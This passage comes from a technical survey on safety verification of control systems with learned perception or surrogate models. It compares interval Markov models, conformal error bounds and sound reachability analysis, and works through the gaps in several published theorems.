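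In a separate comparison, halving the cell width from 1 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent. The second figure does not fit the 69 to 84 per cent reported elsewhere for the same cell size and α. The paper gives two different noise levels for the training environment, which may explain the discrepancy.

The validation scores were between 0.65 and 0.78 in the original environment and zero in ten environments where the estimates were off by 2.45 units or more. Even at 2.45 units, the success rate had fallen to about 50 per cent. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether these were inside or outside the model. The experiment therefore shows that the score detects severe changes, but not how it responds to moderate ones.

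The second case study is Mountain Car with noisy images. Its model has 1,008 cells and about 23,000 transitions, and guarantees success with probability 99.91 per cent from two reported states. In both states, the car is already moving at close to its maximum speed and is only three or four steps from the goal, so the result gives little evidence about the difficult part of the task, rocking out of the valley.

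### Gaps between the theorem and the algorithm

The theorem for the original environment assumes that all the intervals hold at once. The algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a cell, but not among the cells. With α = 0.05 and 576 cells, an average of up to 29 cells could contain a wrong interval. Also dividing α by the number of cells, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, would fix this but widen the intervals.

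The validation has a similar problem. The theorem needs the probability that every cell fits, but the score for the whole system is the median over the cells. If new lighting ruined perception in a tenth of the cells, the median might hardly change. Peper and colleagues mention the minimum as a more conservative choice, but even that can be higher than the probability that all cells fit at once.

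The algorithm also creates intervals only for estimates that occur in the data. With 200 samples, it has a 13 per cent chance of missing an estimate that occurs 1 per cent of the time. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this problem for one class of systems by choosing the number of samples so that every transition probability is either exactly zero or in an interval that excludes zero. The paper's method for nonlinear systems still produces some intervals that start at zero, because its over-approximation can include transitions that don't appear in any sample.

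Finally, Peper and colleagues compute the possible moves between cells by running the control loop only from the corners of each cell. This can miss behaviour inside the cell, just as simulating only the endpoints of an initial set can miss behaviour between them. Their models contained all the sampled trajectories, which tests this step but does not prove it sound.

The studies differ in what they prove, test and assume:

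| Condition | Păsăreanu and colleagues | Cleaveland and colleagues | Peper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the state, errors are independent between frames | assumed | assumed; braking runs test it indirectly | assumed; true by design in the experiments |
| The model includes every move between cells | assumed | required of the plant model, which standard methods can prove | tested on sampled runs |
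| Detection or estimation varies little within a cell | assumed | assumed limit on the variation; result tested | assumed |
| The data represent the deployment environment | assumed | assumed | tested with new data |

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Independence between frames is probably the most doubtful of these assumptions, because consecutive images share the same glare, dirt and background. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of frames overall, but half of all misses are followed by another miss. The probability of a miss after a correct frame is then 2.6 per cent. The probability of two consecutive misses in three frames is

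0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.026 × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 per cent,

which is almost eight times the upper bound of 0.49 per cent from the interval model. The overall miss rate still lies within the interval. Peper and colleagues' validation would not notice the problem either, because it counts estimates in each cell and ignores their order.

Driving simulations suggest that this matters in practice. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 study of cars following other vehicles, the share of runs without a collision stopped rising once the detection rate reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, notes that sequences of errors cause hazards, while tests of perception components use single frames. It calls for an explicit formula that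 bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of single-frame errors.

An interval model's bound holds even when errors are dependent, as long as the probability of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the interval. But here that probability jumps to 50 per cent after a miss. The chain already has a "one miss" state, so estimating a separate probability for that state would fix the problem. If errors depend on more of the past, the model needs more states, and each needs its own data.

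### When probabilities are worth the extra assumptions

A set-valued bound can be too coarse if single errors are large but rarely occur together. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) show this with TaxiNet's confusion data in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, which studies shields that block a controller's action if it is too likely to be unsafe. A shield that tracks only which states are possible, not how likely they are, found no safe strategy and blocked almost every run from the start. With a shield that used interval probabilities and a memory of past observations, 25.5 per cent of the runs failed and 21.5 per cent got stuck because the shield had blocked every action. The formal guarantee was much weaker than the observed performance. At the strictest setting, it ensured only a 36 per cent chance of staying safe for 20 steps, whereas 66 to 73 per cent of runs did not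 fail.

They also compared their method with a shield based on conformal sets, using simulated perception data. At its safest setting, fewer runs failed with the conformal shield than with their method (12.5 per cent, compared with 32), but more got stuck (85.5 per cent, compared with 46).

The probability of each estimate in a given state also stays the same when the controller changes. A conformal bound calibrated on runs of the old controller can become invalid, because the new one visits different states. The average probability over a coarse cell can still change, since the new controller may visit a different part of the cell more often. A change in the weather can alter the probabilities in each state, so both approaches then need new data.

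For small, continuous errors that persist, the whole-run conformal bounds of Geng and colleagues usually work better because they allow any dependence between the frames of a run. They also work with continuous plant models, whereas probabilistic model checking needs an explicit, low-dimensional model. Interval Markov models are most useful when perception has a few distinct outputs, several errors are needed to cause a failure, and there are enough independent runs to estimate how those errors follow one another.

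## Verifying a surrogate learned from trajectories

A perception model is fitted to data and replaces one component of the control loop. If the plant is also a black box, an engineer can fit a similar model, called a surrogate, to the plant or to the entire loop. A bad surrogate can waste time or miss a violation during falsification, but in a safety proof it can lead us to declare an unsafe system safe. Proving that the surrogate is safe is therefore useful only if we can also bound the gap between it and the real system.

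### Adding the gap to the reachable set

The basic method has four steps:

1. Sample trajectories of the real system, or of a trusted simulator, and fit the surrogate to them.
2. Compute a sound enclosure S_t of the surrogate's reachable set at every step t, starting from all of X₀.
3. Run the real system from fresh initial states and measure how far each run strays from the surrogate's prediction. This difference is the residual. Conformal prediction turns the residuals into a bound r.
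4. Enlarge every S_t by r.

Let x̂_t be the surrogate's prediction from x₀, and suppose that the real state x_t is within r of x̂_t at every step. Since x̂_t lies in S_t,

x_t ∈ S_t ⊕ B(r),

where B(r) is the ball of radius r around zero and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. If r bounds the residuals of a new run with probability at least 1 − α, the whole run stays inside the enlarged sets with at least that probability.

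Suppose we do not know the equation of the running example, and the real loop has small disturbances. We fit the surrogate x̂⁺ = 0.5x, which reaches [0, 0.5] from [0, 1] after one step and [0, 0.031] after five. We then run the real loop 199 times for five steps and record the largest residual in each run. Say the 190th smallest is 0.02. We enlarge the surrogate's sets by 0.02 on each side, which gives [−0.02, 0.52] after one step and [−0.02, 0.051] after five. A new run from the same distribution stays inside all five enlarged sets with probability at least 95 per cent.

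The calibration runs have to be separate from the training runs because a surrogate usually fits its training data better than new data. A poor surrogate has large residuals, which lead to a large r, but the result is still valid. The result does require a sound enclosure in the second step, because otherwise x̂_t might lie outside S_t.

### Errors at each step or over the whole run

An early design, from Gupta and Hwang's *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020), trains a network to predict how the state changes and estimates a box of modelling errors from validation data. Its reachability analysis enlarges the reachable set throughout the computation by treating the error as an adversarial disturbance that can take any value in the box at any moment.

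In the running example, an error of up to 0.02 per step gives an enlargement of 0.039 after five steps, because the loop halves the old error before adding the new one. If the loop did not shrink errors, the enlargement would reach 1 after 50 steps. The actual error would reach 1 only if all 50 errors had maximum size and the same direction. If the errors are independent and uniform between −0.02 and 0.02, their sum stays within about 0.16 of zero in 95 per cent of runs.

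Measuring the residual over a whole run accounts for this cancellation and for any correction by the controller. The resulting bound applies only to the horizon used in calibration. A per-step bound is easier to reuse over a longer horizon, but it then has to hold at more steps.

### Neural surrogates for the entire loop

Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, combine a learned predictor, reachability analysis of that predictor and a conformal error bound. They calibrate a separate bound for each state variable at each time step and add up the error rates. With four variables, 50 steps and a total error rate of α = 0.05, each of the 200 bounds gets an error rate of 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

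*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) replaces these 200 bounds with a single score per run. The score is the largest of the products w_j·R_j, where R_j is the residual of component j (one variable at one time) and the weights w_j put positions, speeds and angles on a common scale. A conformal bound q on the score bounds every R_j by q/w_j simultaneously, so the usual minimum of 19 runs is enough.

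The surrogate is a network that takes the initial state and predicts all later states in one pass. It replaces both the plant and the controller, so a tool that bounds network outputs can compute the reachable sets without following the feedback loop step by step. The size of the original controller does not matter. However, the surrogate grows with the horizon (12 variables and 50 steps require 600 outputs), and a new controller requires new data and calibration.

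Hashemi and colleagues also train the network and the weights to minimise the size of the final enlargement instead of the usual squared error, using an estimate of the required quantile. A surrogate with a lower mean squared error can have a larger bound. Suppose surrogate A has an error of 0.1 in 90 per cent of runs and 1.0 in the rest, while surrogate B always has an error of 0.4. A has the lower mean squared error, 0.109 compared with 0.16, but its 95 per cent bound is 1.0 and B's is 0.4. Hashemi and colleagues report noticeably better data efficiency and less conservative sets than with the 2023 method.

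The method also allows for a difference between simulator and reality. If the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the two, calibrating at error rate α − τ is enough. For α = 0.05 and τ = 0.02, this uses roughly the 97th percentile of the scores instead of the 95th and raises the minimum number of runs from 19 to about 33. If τ is as large as α, the method gives no bound. The user has to supply τ and cannot tell from simulated runs alone whether it is large enough.

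Two later works build on this scheme. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) adds principal component analysis, and *Multi-step reachability with asymmetric conformal prediction for safety-critical autonomous systems* (Chaabra, 2025) extends the one-pass prediction to multi-step reachability.

### Linear surrogates and a change of controller

A calibration based on closed-loop runs can fail when the controller changes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, reduce this problem by modeling the plant separately from the controller. They fit a linear plant model by least squares, predict each run from its initial state and actual inputs, and calibrate only the prediction error. If the plant is linear, the controller affects this error only through inaccuracies in the fitted model.

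The method, CDDR, represents sets as zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes described by a centre and a list of vectors. Applying a linear map to a zonotope, or taking the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, gives another zonotope, so propagating them through a linear model causes no wrapping effect. Each run's score is its largest prediction error, measured in standard deviations from the training data.

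CDDR also gives a stronger guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction, whose 95 per cent coverage is an average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration runs, the ordinary method uses the fifth largest score, and in repeated experiments its actual coverage fell below 95 per cent for 44 per cent of the calibration sets. CDDR uses the second largest score. This fails only if at most one of the 100 runs is among the worst 5 per cent of all possible runs, which has probability

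0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7 per cent.

The guarantee is that, with at least 95 per cent confidence over the random draw of calibration runs, a new run has at least a 95 per cent probability of staying inside all the sets. This requires at least 59 calibration runs, whatever the horizon. The stronger guarantee increases the final set's volume by 27 per cent at 100 runs and by 6 per cent at 1,000 runs.

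Huang and colleagues tested CDDR on a linear system with five state variables over five steps, using 100 runs for training, 100 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. They compared it with two methods that calibrate the states directly. One measures how far the states lie outside the surrogate's reachable set, and the other fits a box around the observed states. The table shows the share of test runs that stayed inside the sets.

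| Test conditions | CDDR | Distance from surrogate's set | Box around states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Initial states at the corners of X₀ | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| New feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corners, with an extreme constant input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |
| Volume of final set | 0.0036 | 0.00062 | 0.00059 |

CDDR's final set has the same volume as a five-dimensional cube with sides of 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the initial set. Using one-step errors instead of whole-run errors would have made the final set 11 times as large by volume, or about 1.6 times as wide in each dimension.

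The coverage under new controllers is an experimental result, and none of the tested controllers was a neural network. Guaranteeing that coverage would require a bound on the fitted model's error, and Huang and colleagues leave estimating such a bound from data to future work.

The sets must also allow for any permitted input at any step, whatever the state. If we model the plant of the running example as x + u, with u between −0.5 and 0, the surrogate's sets are [−0.5, 1], [−1, 1], [−1.5, 1] and so on. These are the naive interval enclosures, because the analysis ignores the feedback. The benchmark hardly tests this weakness, because its inputs vary by only 2.5 per cent around their central value and the horizon is a quarter of a second. For a plant that needs feedback to stay stable, a surrogate of the closed loop would give much smaller sets, but they would no longer apply to other controllers.

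Another method compared with CDDR uses matrix zonotopes to enclose every linear model consistent with the data and a known noise bound. Its final sets were 2.6 times as large as CDDR's for one type of noise and 47 million times as large for another, a factor of about 34 in each dimension. Part of the difference comes from CDDR's weaker guarantee, which allows it to leave out 5 per cent of runs, while the matrix zonotope method covers every noise sequence within the bound.

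For nonlinear systems, Huang and colleagues fit a separate linear model for each time step. On a two-dimensional example without a controller, average coverage was 99.96 per cent, and using a single linear model instead would have made the final set 2.8 times as large. The guarantee for runs from the calibration distribution still holds, but the argument about changing the controller applies only to linear systems.

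### Learned dynamics and a neural policy

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural policy together with a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the policy's command. To check the policy, they pick an initial state, predict the trajectory and surround each predicted state with a set given by its conformal error bound. The initial state passes if none of these sets touches the unsafe region. For box-shaped limits, this only requires comparing each coordinate with its limit. For more complicated cases, they name α,β-CROWN as a suitable verifier.

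They do not propagate a whole initial set. Instead, they check 2,000 fresh random initial states, after calibrating the error bounds on 1,000 other trajectories. If a share p̂ of the N initial states pass, their theorem puts the probability that a run is safe at no less than

(p̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ).

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, this formula can certify at most 83 per cent, even if every initial state passes. The theorem also assumes that conformal coverage holds for every fixed initial state, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee.

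The experiments cover seven settings, including a pole on a cart, lane following, drones and a navigation task with 72 observed variables. Ma and colleagues measure performance by the certified probability of safety rather than by the size of the sets. In the cart task, their policy kept a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five competing training methods had one beyond 20 steps. Two competing methods did as well on the drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to hover in place instead of flying to the target.

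Much of this improvement comes from training the policy to be easy to certify. The method is less impressive as a test of a finished policy. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, an engineer could use the simple formula for a search that finds no failures to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence and without a surrogate, that at least 99.7 per cent of runs are safe. The surrogate is more useful during training, because it provides gradients, and for checking new safety requirements without running the real system again.

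### When the certificate itself is learned

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) starts from a known model of the system. It uses DeepReach, a tool that trains a network to approximate a value function that is positive wherever the system can avoid a collision. The exact function solves a partial differential equation, but solving that equation on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. DeepReach therefore learns the safe set itself, along with a control policy, and learning errors can make that set too large.

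To check the learned set, Lin and Bansal draw N random states from it, simulate the learned policy from each and count the failures k. They then find an ε for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. For k = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula for a search without failures. Lin and Bansal derive the bound both from conformal prediction and from scenario optimisation, the theory of optimisation with random constraints, and show that the two lead to the same result.

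This method involves no sound reachability computation, and its statistical argument would work equally well for a set drawn by hand. The network provides a good candidate set and an accompanying policy.

Their main example has three cars that must avoid one another, with nine state variables in total. About 3.7 million simulations without a failure would certify that 99.999 per cent of a set is safe. Accepting 731 failures lowered the certified share to 99.974 per cent but raised the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81, apparently measured as a share of the state space. An engineer can test many candidate sets and keep the best. If each certificate has a probability of at most β = 10⁻¹⁶ of being wrong, the probability that any of a thousand is wrong is at most 10⁻¹³.

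The simulations can also improve the certificate. Lin and Bansal retrain the network on the simulated outcomes, then test the new set. For a rocket that must land without entering no-go zones, no part of the original set reached the required 99.99 per cent, but retraining produced a certified set with a volume of 0.19. For the three cars, retraining increased the volume only from 0.782 to 0.8.

### Surrogates with a proved error

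If the equations of the system are known, we can prove a bound on the surrogate's error instead of estimating it. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, in *Neural Abstractions* (2022), do this for a system dx/dt = f(x) on a region of interest. They train a small ReLU network N(x) on sampled values of f and ask the solver dReal whether the error exceeds ε anywhere in the region. If dReal finds such a point, they add it and nearby points to the training data and try again. If it proves that there is none, every trajectory of the original system in that region is also a trajectory of

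dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

because d can always equal the difference between f(x) and N(x). A safety proof for this system therefore holds for the original system too, with no probability attached.

In the earlier example, the initial set is [−0.01, 1] and negative states do not move, so the surrogate 0.5x is wrong by up to 0.005 per step for those states. A solver with access to the equation can prove this bound, which gives the enclosure [−0.01, 0.041] after five steps, compared with the true set [−0.01, 0.031]. Conformal calibration at α = 0.05 would almost certainly give a residual bound of zero, because only 1 per cent of the initial states are negative. The probabilistic guarantee would hold, but the computed set would miss the run that starts at −0.01, as DryVR's did.

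The solver can check every point of the region at once only if it has a formula for f. A simulator returns values only at the points where someone runs it. A surrogate can therefore be learned from sampled data alone, but proving a bound on its error requires a known model.

A known model may seem to make the surrogate unnecessary, but the surrogate can be easier to analyse. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so Abate and colleagues can pass it to SpaceEx, a reachability tool for systems that switch between linear modes. They compare this approach with running Flow* on the original equations:

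| System | Flow* (s) | Neural abstraction (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 215 |
| Steam governor | 62 | 219 |
| Exponential | bounds blew up after 1,034 | 308 |
| Water tank | not possible | 49 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | not possible | 19 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | not possible | 59 |

The surrogate is slower on the first two systems but succeeds on four where Flow* fails. Flow* relies on derivatives, which are unbounded in the non-Lipschitz systems. The networks have only 10 to 28 neurons, and none of the systems is described as having a neural controller. Abate and colleagues write that their experiments are limited to low-dimensional models and that certifying the error takes the most time.

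Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, replace the controller rather than the plant. Their original controller is a safety filter, which solves an optimisation problem at every state to find the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. A network learns to imitate the filter, and CROWN and interval analysis enclose the reachable set of the resulting loop. If the network's command differs from the filter's by at most M, and nearby trajectories separate at a constant rate c, the enclosure must grow by

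r_t = ℓ·M·(e^(ct) − 1)/c,

where ℓ bounds the effect of a command on the state's rate of change. With ℓ = 1 and M = 0.19, r_t never exceeds 0.19 if c = −1, but it reaches 1.2 after two seconds if c = 1.

In the experiments, which used a plant with two state variables, computing the boxes from 12 initial sets over a ten-second horizon took about 2.15 seconds. These results are not fully proved because the theorem assumes a valid M. Ajeyemi and colleagues use the largest error on the training grid as M, which was 0.19 in one experiment and 0.26 in the other, but the error could be larger between grid points.

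The proof also has a gap. It takes the rate c from the linear part of CROWN's bounds and treats the rest of the network's output as the same for both trajectories, although that remainder depends on the state. Suppose the network's loop is dx/dt = ReLU(x), the true controller adds a constant M, and the initial set is [−1, 1]. For x₀ = 0.5, the two trajectories are 0.65M apart after half a second, but the printed formula gives a bound below 0.6M. Using a bound on the slope of the network itself would repair the proof but make r_t larger.

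## Which part of the combined claim is sound and which is probabilistic

Several of the schemes above end in a claim such as "with probability at least 95 per cent, the whole run stays inside the computed sets". The sets come from a sound reachability analysis, and the 95 per cent comes from data. We can assess such a claim by writing out the argument behind it and testing each premise.

### Why the proof adds no probability of error

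The argument is clearest in the main theorem of Geng and colleagues. Let v_k be the perception error at step k and H(x) the error bound that applies in state x.

1. With probability at least 1 − α, a run respects the bound at every step: ‖v_k‖ ≤ H(x_k) for all k from 0 to T.
2. If a run respects the bound at every step, all its states lie in the computed sets.
3. The whole run therefore stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 1 − α.

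Step 2 follows by the same induction as for perception abstractions, so a run can leave the sets only after breaking the bound. The probability of leaving the sets is therefore at most the probability of breaking the bound.

Step 2 is not probabilistic. It holds for each run, however unlikely, and does not require the errors to be independent of each other or of the initial state. If the reachability analysis could fail with probability β, we would have to subtract β as well.

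Respecting the calibrated error bound guarantees that a run stays inside the sets, but a run can exceed the bound and still stay inside, so the true probability of containment is often higher than the claimed one. In the main experiment of Huang and colleagues, 98.0 per cent of test runs respected the bound, but 100.00 per cent stayed inside the sets. The sets have to cover every combination of initial state, input and permitted error, and a run with one large error is rarely at the extreme of all three.

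Step 2 also assumes that the plant model is right, and α does not cover this assumption. Geng and colleagues' model of the racing car assumes that the tyres never slip. If they slip, the car can leave the computed sets even when every perception error stays within its bound.

### Where the failures can lie

Three claims about safety sound similar:

- Every run from every initial state is safe.
- From every initial state, at least 99 per cent of runs are safe.
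- If we draw the initial state at random, the run is safe with probability at least 99 per cent.

Each claim implies the next, but not the other way round. Sound analysis is meant to prove the first claim, while the argument above proves only the third.

The running example with perception errors, x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x + v), shows the difference. Suppose the initial state is uniform on [0, 1] and x must never fall below −0.2. The error is at most 0.1 except when x is between 0.70 and 0.71, where a reflection raises it to 3. A run that starts outside this band never enters it, because its next state is at most 0.55. The bound of 0.1 therefore holds for 99 per cent of runs, and given this bound, sound analysis proves that x stays above −0.2. The 99 per cent claim is correct, but every run that starts in the band jumps to about −1.15 and violates the requirement.

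A sound proof for the initial set also covers each of its subsets, but the probabilistic claim does not. For a subset that makes up a share s of the initial distribution, the failure probability can be as high as α/s. Here it is 10 per cent for starts in [0.7, 0.8] and 100 per cent for starts in that band, so a robot that starts every morning from a charging dock in the band fails every day. A small α also does not limit how severe a failure can be because, as Liu and colleagues stress, a region with little probability can still lie far from the estimated set.

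### Average coverage and coverage at a fixed state

By Markov's inequality, if the failure probability averages at most α over the initial states, then at most a fraction α/t of those states can have a failure probability of t or more. For α = 0.01, up to 10 per cent of initial states could have a failure probability of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent could fail every time.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives bounds of this kind from the ordinary conformal guarantee and Cantelli's inequality, which accounts for how much coverage varies between inputs. If the failure probability averages 1 per cent and has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, at most 4.7 per cent of states can have a failure probability of 10 per cent or more. The standard deviation must be estimated from data, and the practical version of the theorem assumes an estimator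 of coverage with a known limit on its error.

We cannot demand 99 per cent coverage at every state. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts earlier proofs that any method with this property, for all distributions, must return intervals of infinite expected length unless the distribution is discrete. The reason is that we could change the system's behaviour around any initial state x₀, in a neighbourhood so small that the calibration runs would almost certainly miss it. The data would look the same, so the method would return the same bound, which would also have to cover the changed behaviour, however extreme.

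*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It shows that coverage at each input is equivalent to average coverage over a different family of distributions, and uses this equivalence to rule out nontrivial guarantees.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that coverage within large regions is possible. In the example, we could divide [0, 1] into ten cells and calibrate each separately at α = 0.01. The reflection now affects 10 per cent of the runs in its cell, so given enough runs, the bound for that cell would almost certainly include it. In each cell, runs starting in a band of width 0.001 could still fall outside the bound. Every cell needs at least 99 calibration runs, so the total number of runs needed grows with the number of cells, and therefore exponentially with the number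 of state variables.

### A theorem that needs the stronger kind

Ma and colleagues calibrate error bounds for a learned model of the plant, then check for each of N random initial states whether the predicted trajectory, enlarged by those bounds, avoids the unsafe region. Their theorem multiplies the share of passing states by 1 − α. This is valid if the bounds cover at least 1 − α of the runs from every fixed initial state, which the theorem assumes. But the paper's conformal procedure draws initial states at random, so it guarantees this coverage only on average over initial states.

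Suppose half of the initial states pass the check and α = 0.1, so the product is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Suppose also that every run that breaks the error bound starts from a state that passed, and that all these runs are unsafe. If every run from the other half is unsafe too, only 40 per cent of runs are safe, although average coverage is still 90 per cent.

Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α repairs the claim. A run is certainly safe if its initial state passes and the run respects the bounds, and the probability of both is at least the probability of passing minus α. If nearly all states pass, this change lowers the bound very little. If 2,000 sampled states all pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a true passing share of at least 97.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With α = 0.1, multiplying then gives 87.3 per cent and subtracting gives 87.0 per cent.

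The theorem also multiplies by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that Hoeffding's inequality fails. This mixes two kinds of probability. The policy's true safety probability is fixed, while the share of sampled states that pass depends on the draw. In a very lucky draw, all 2,000 states could pass even if the policy is much less safe than the formula allows, and multiplying by 0.95 does not prevent that. It would be more accurate to omit the factor and state the result with confidence 1 − δ.

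### Reusing the calibration runs

Conformal prediction needs a score function that does not depend on the calibration runs. Huang and colleagues make this explicit in their proof. They compute the model and the error scaling from training runs alone, so once those runs are fixed, the score is a fixed function of a trajectory. The calibration scores and the new score are then independent draws from one distribution.

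In the extreme case, a surrogate that memorises the calibration runs has no error on them, so the conformal bound would be zero and the error on almost every new run would exceed it.

Milder forms of reuse are harder to notice. Say an engineer tries 20 partitions of the state space, computes a bound for each from the same 199 runs at α = 0.05, and keeps the partition with the smallest bound. If the partitions are equally good and their bounds vary independently, the chosen bound fails for about 8 per cent of new runs instead of 5. A genetic algorithm that examines thousands of partitions could raise the failure rate further, although the similarity between its candidates limits the effect.

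Setting some runs aside solves the problem but leaves fewer scores for the final bound. Geng and colleagues did this when choosing their regions. Ma and colleagues use 100 of their 1,000 calibration trajectories to choose the weights of different time steps and the other 900 to compute the bounds.

The error rate α also has to be fixed in advance. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that an earlier reachability paper wrongly set α from the number of violations counted in the data. They correct for this by dividing the permitted probability of a misleading sample among the K + 1 counts possible with K calibration runs, which makes the bound valid for whichever count occurs.

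If the set is already fixed, the holdout method is better. It counts violations in fresh runs, as Lin and Bansal do for their learned safe sets. If 1,000 fresh runs produce no violations, it bounds the violation rate at 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 1.0 per cent for the corrected conformal bound.

### Changing the controller after calibration

A new controller can invalidate a conformal bound, but the bound can sometimes be corrected. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) studies controllers that engineers improve in episodes, and adds an offset to the bound for each change. For example, if the new controller raises the score by at most 0.02 from any initial state, a bound of 0.10 becomes 0.12.

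Huang and colleagues derive a similar correction for linear plants, where the controller affects the prediction error only through errors in the fitted model. Let ρ be an upper bound on that effect, in the units of the score, over all permitted initial states and inputs. Raising the threshold by 2ρ then makes the guarantee valid for any controller that uses the permitted inputs, provided the noise distribution stays the same. The factor of two is needed because the model error affects both the calibration scores and the score of the new run.

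A controller that reacts to its own uncertainty can break exchangeability even when the controller itself is unchanged. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measures this for robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The calibration runs replan at fixed times, whereas the adaptive controller replans more often when an uncertainty score is high, so it oversamples the moments when the score is likely to exceed its threshold. The intended rate was 10 per cent, but the measured rate was 15.6 per cent on runs with fixed replanning times and 33.3 per cent on the adaptive controller's own runs. The paper therefore claims the conformal rate only for a monitor that does not influence the robot.

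*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) studies a controller that stabilises the frequency of a power grid. The controller decides during operation when to issue a certificate, so an error bound for one fixed moment could fail at precisely the moments it chooses. To avoid this problem, the paper scores each whole run by its largest error over every moment at which the controller computed a command. The theorem still assumes that the calibration runs and the new run use the same controller and that the training data are separate from the calibration data.

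Step 2 also remains valid when the surroundings change, such as under new lighting. If the new errors are within the old bound, the car still stays inside the computed sets. But we no longer have evidence for the probability in step 1.

### A bad draw of calibration runs

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. If a calibration set consists of K runs with independent, continuous scores, its coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − l and l, where l is (K + 1)α rounded down. With 199 runs and α = 0.05, the parameters are 190 and 10, and coverage falls below 95 per cent for about 46 per cent of calibration sets.

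Step 2 holds for any calibration set, so the argument works with either kind of guarantee. We can keep the average guarantee, or follow Huang and colleagues and use a higher threshold that gives 95 per cent confidence over the draw of the calibration set. With 199 runs, the higher threshold is the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th. With the 1,500 runs that Geng and colleagues used for Mountain Car, and a single region, it is about the 1,440th smallest instead of the 1,426th. Conformal prediction with a separate calibration set permits this stronger guarantee, but Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, find that some related methods cannot provide it without further assumptions.

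The distinction matters most when an engineer acts only on a "safe" verdict. Suppose the reflection band in the example has width 0.015, so 1.5 per cent of runs fail, and the engineer calibrates with 999 runs at α = 0.01. The bound is then the 990th smallest score. If ten or more calibration runs start in the band, the bound is 3, the analysis must allow large errors everywhere, and the proof fails. In about 7 per cent of calibration sets, nine or fewer runs start in the band, so the bound is at most 0.1 and the tool returns "safe".

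The average guarantee holds easily because the bound covers every run in 93 per cent of draws. But the engineer deploys the system only in the other 7 per cent, where 1.5 per cent of runs fail, exceeding the guaranteed limit of 1 per cent. Requiring 95 per cent confidence changes the bound to the fifth largest score. A wrong "safe" verdict then occurs only if at most four sampled runs come from the band, which happens in fewer than one draw in a thousand.

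### Several estimated parts

If a loop has two estimated parts, such as a camera and a learned plant model, the sound analysis needs both error bounds to hold on the same run. If the bounds fail with probabilities of at most 0.03 and 0.02, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.05, whether or not the failures are independent. The run therefore stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 0.95. Both probabilities must refer to runs of the complete loop, because testing the camera on other trajectories may cover different states.

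Huang and colleagues do this for noisy state measurements. They assume a bound that the noise exceeds with probability at most α_v at any one step. Over N steps, plus the initial state, the total risk is α + (N + 1)α_v, where α is the risk allowed for prediction errors. To reach 95 per cent over five steps, they set α to 0.04 and divide the remaining 0.01 among the six measurements. With 100 calibration runs and this smaller α, they must use the largest score instead of the second largest.

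Shortfalls in confidence add in the same way. If two bounds each hold with 95 per cent confidence over their calibration draws, they are guaranteed to hold together with only 90 per cent confidence. If the same runs record both errors, an engineer can avoid both additions by scaling the errors, using the larger one as each run's score and calibrating once.

A sampled bound inside the reachability analysis adds another kind of risk. PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, estimates neuron ranges from random inputs. If these ranges are wrong, the computed sets stay wrong for every later run, so a 1 per cent risk of this does not mean that one run in a hundred fails. This risk should be counted with the confidence over the calibration draw, not with α.

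### What each scheme proves and what it estimates

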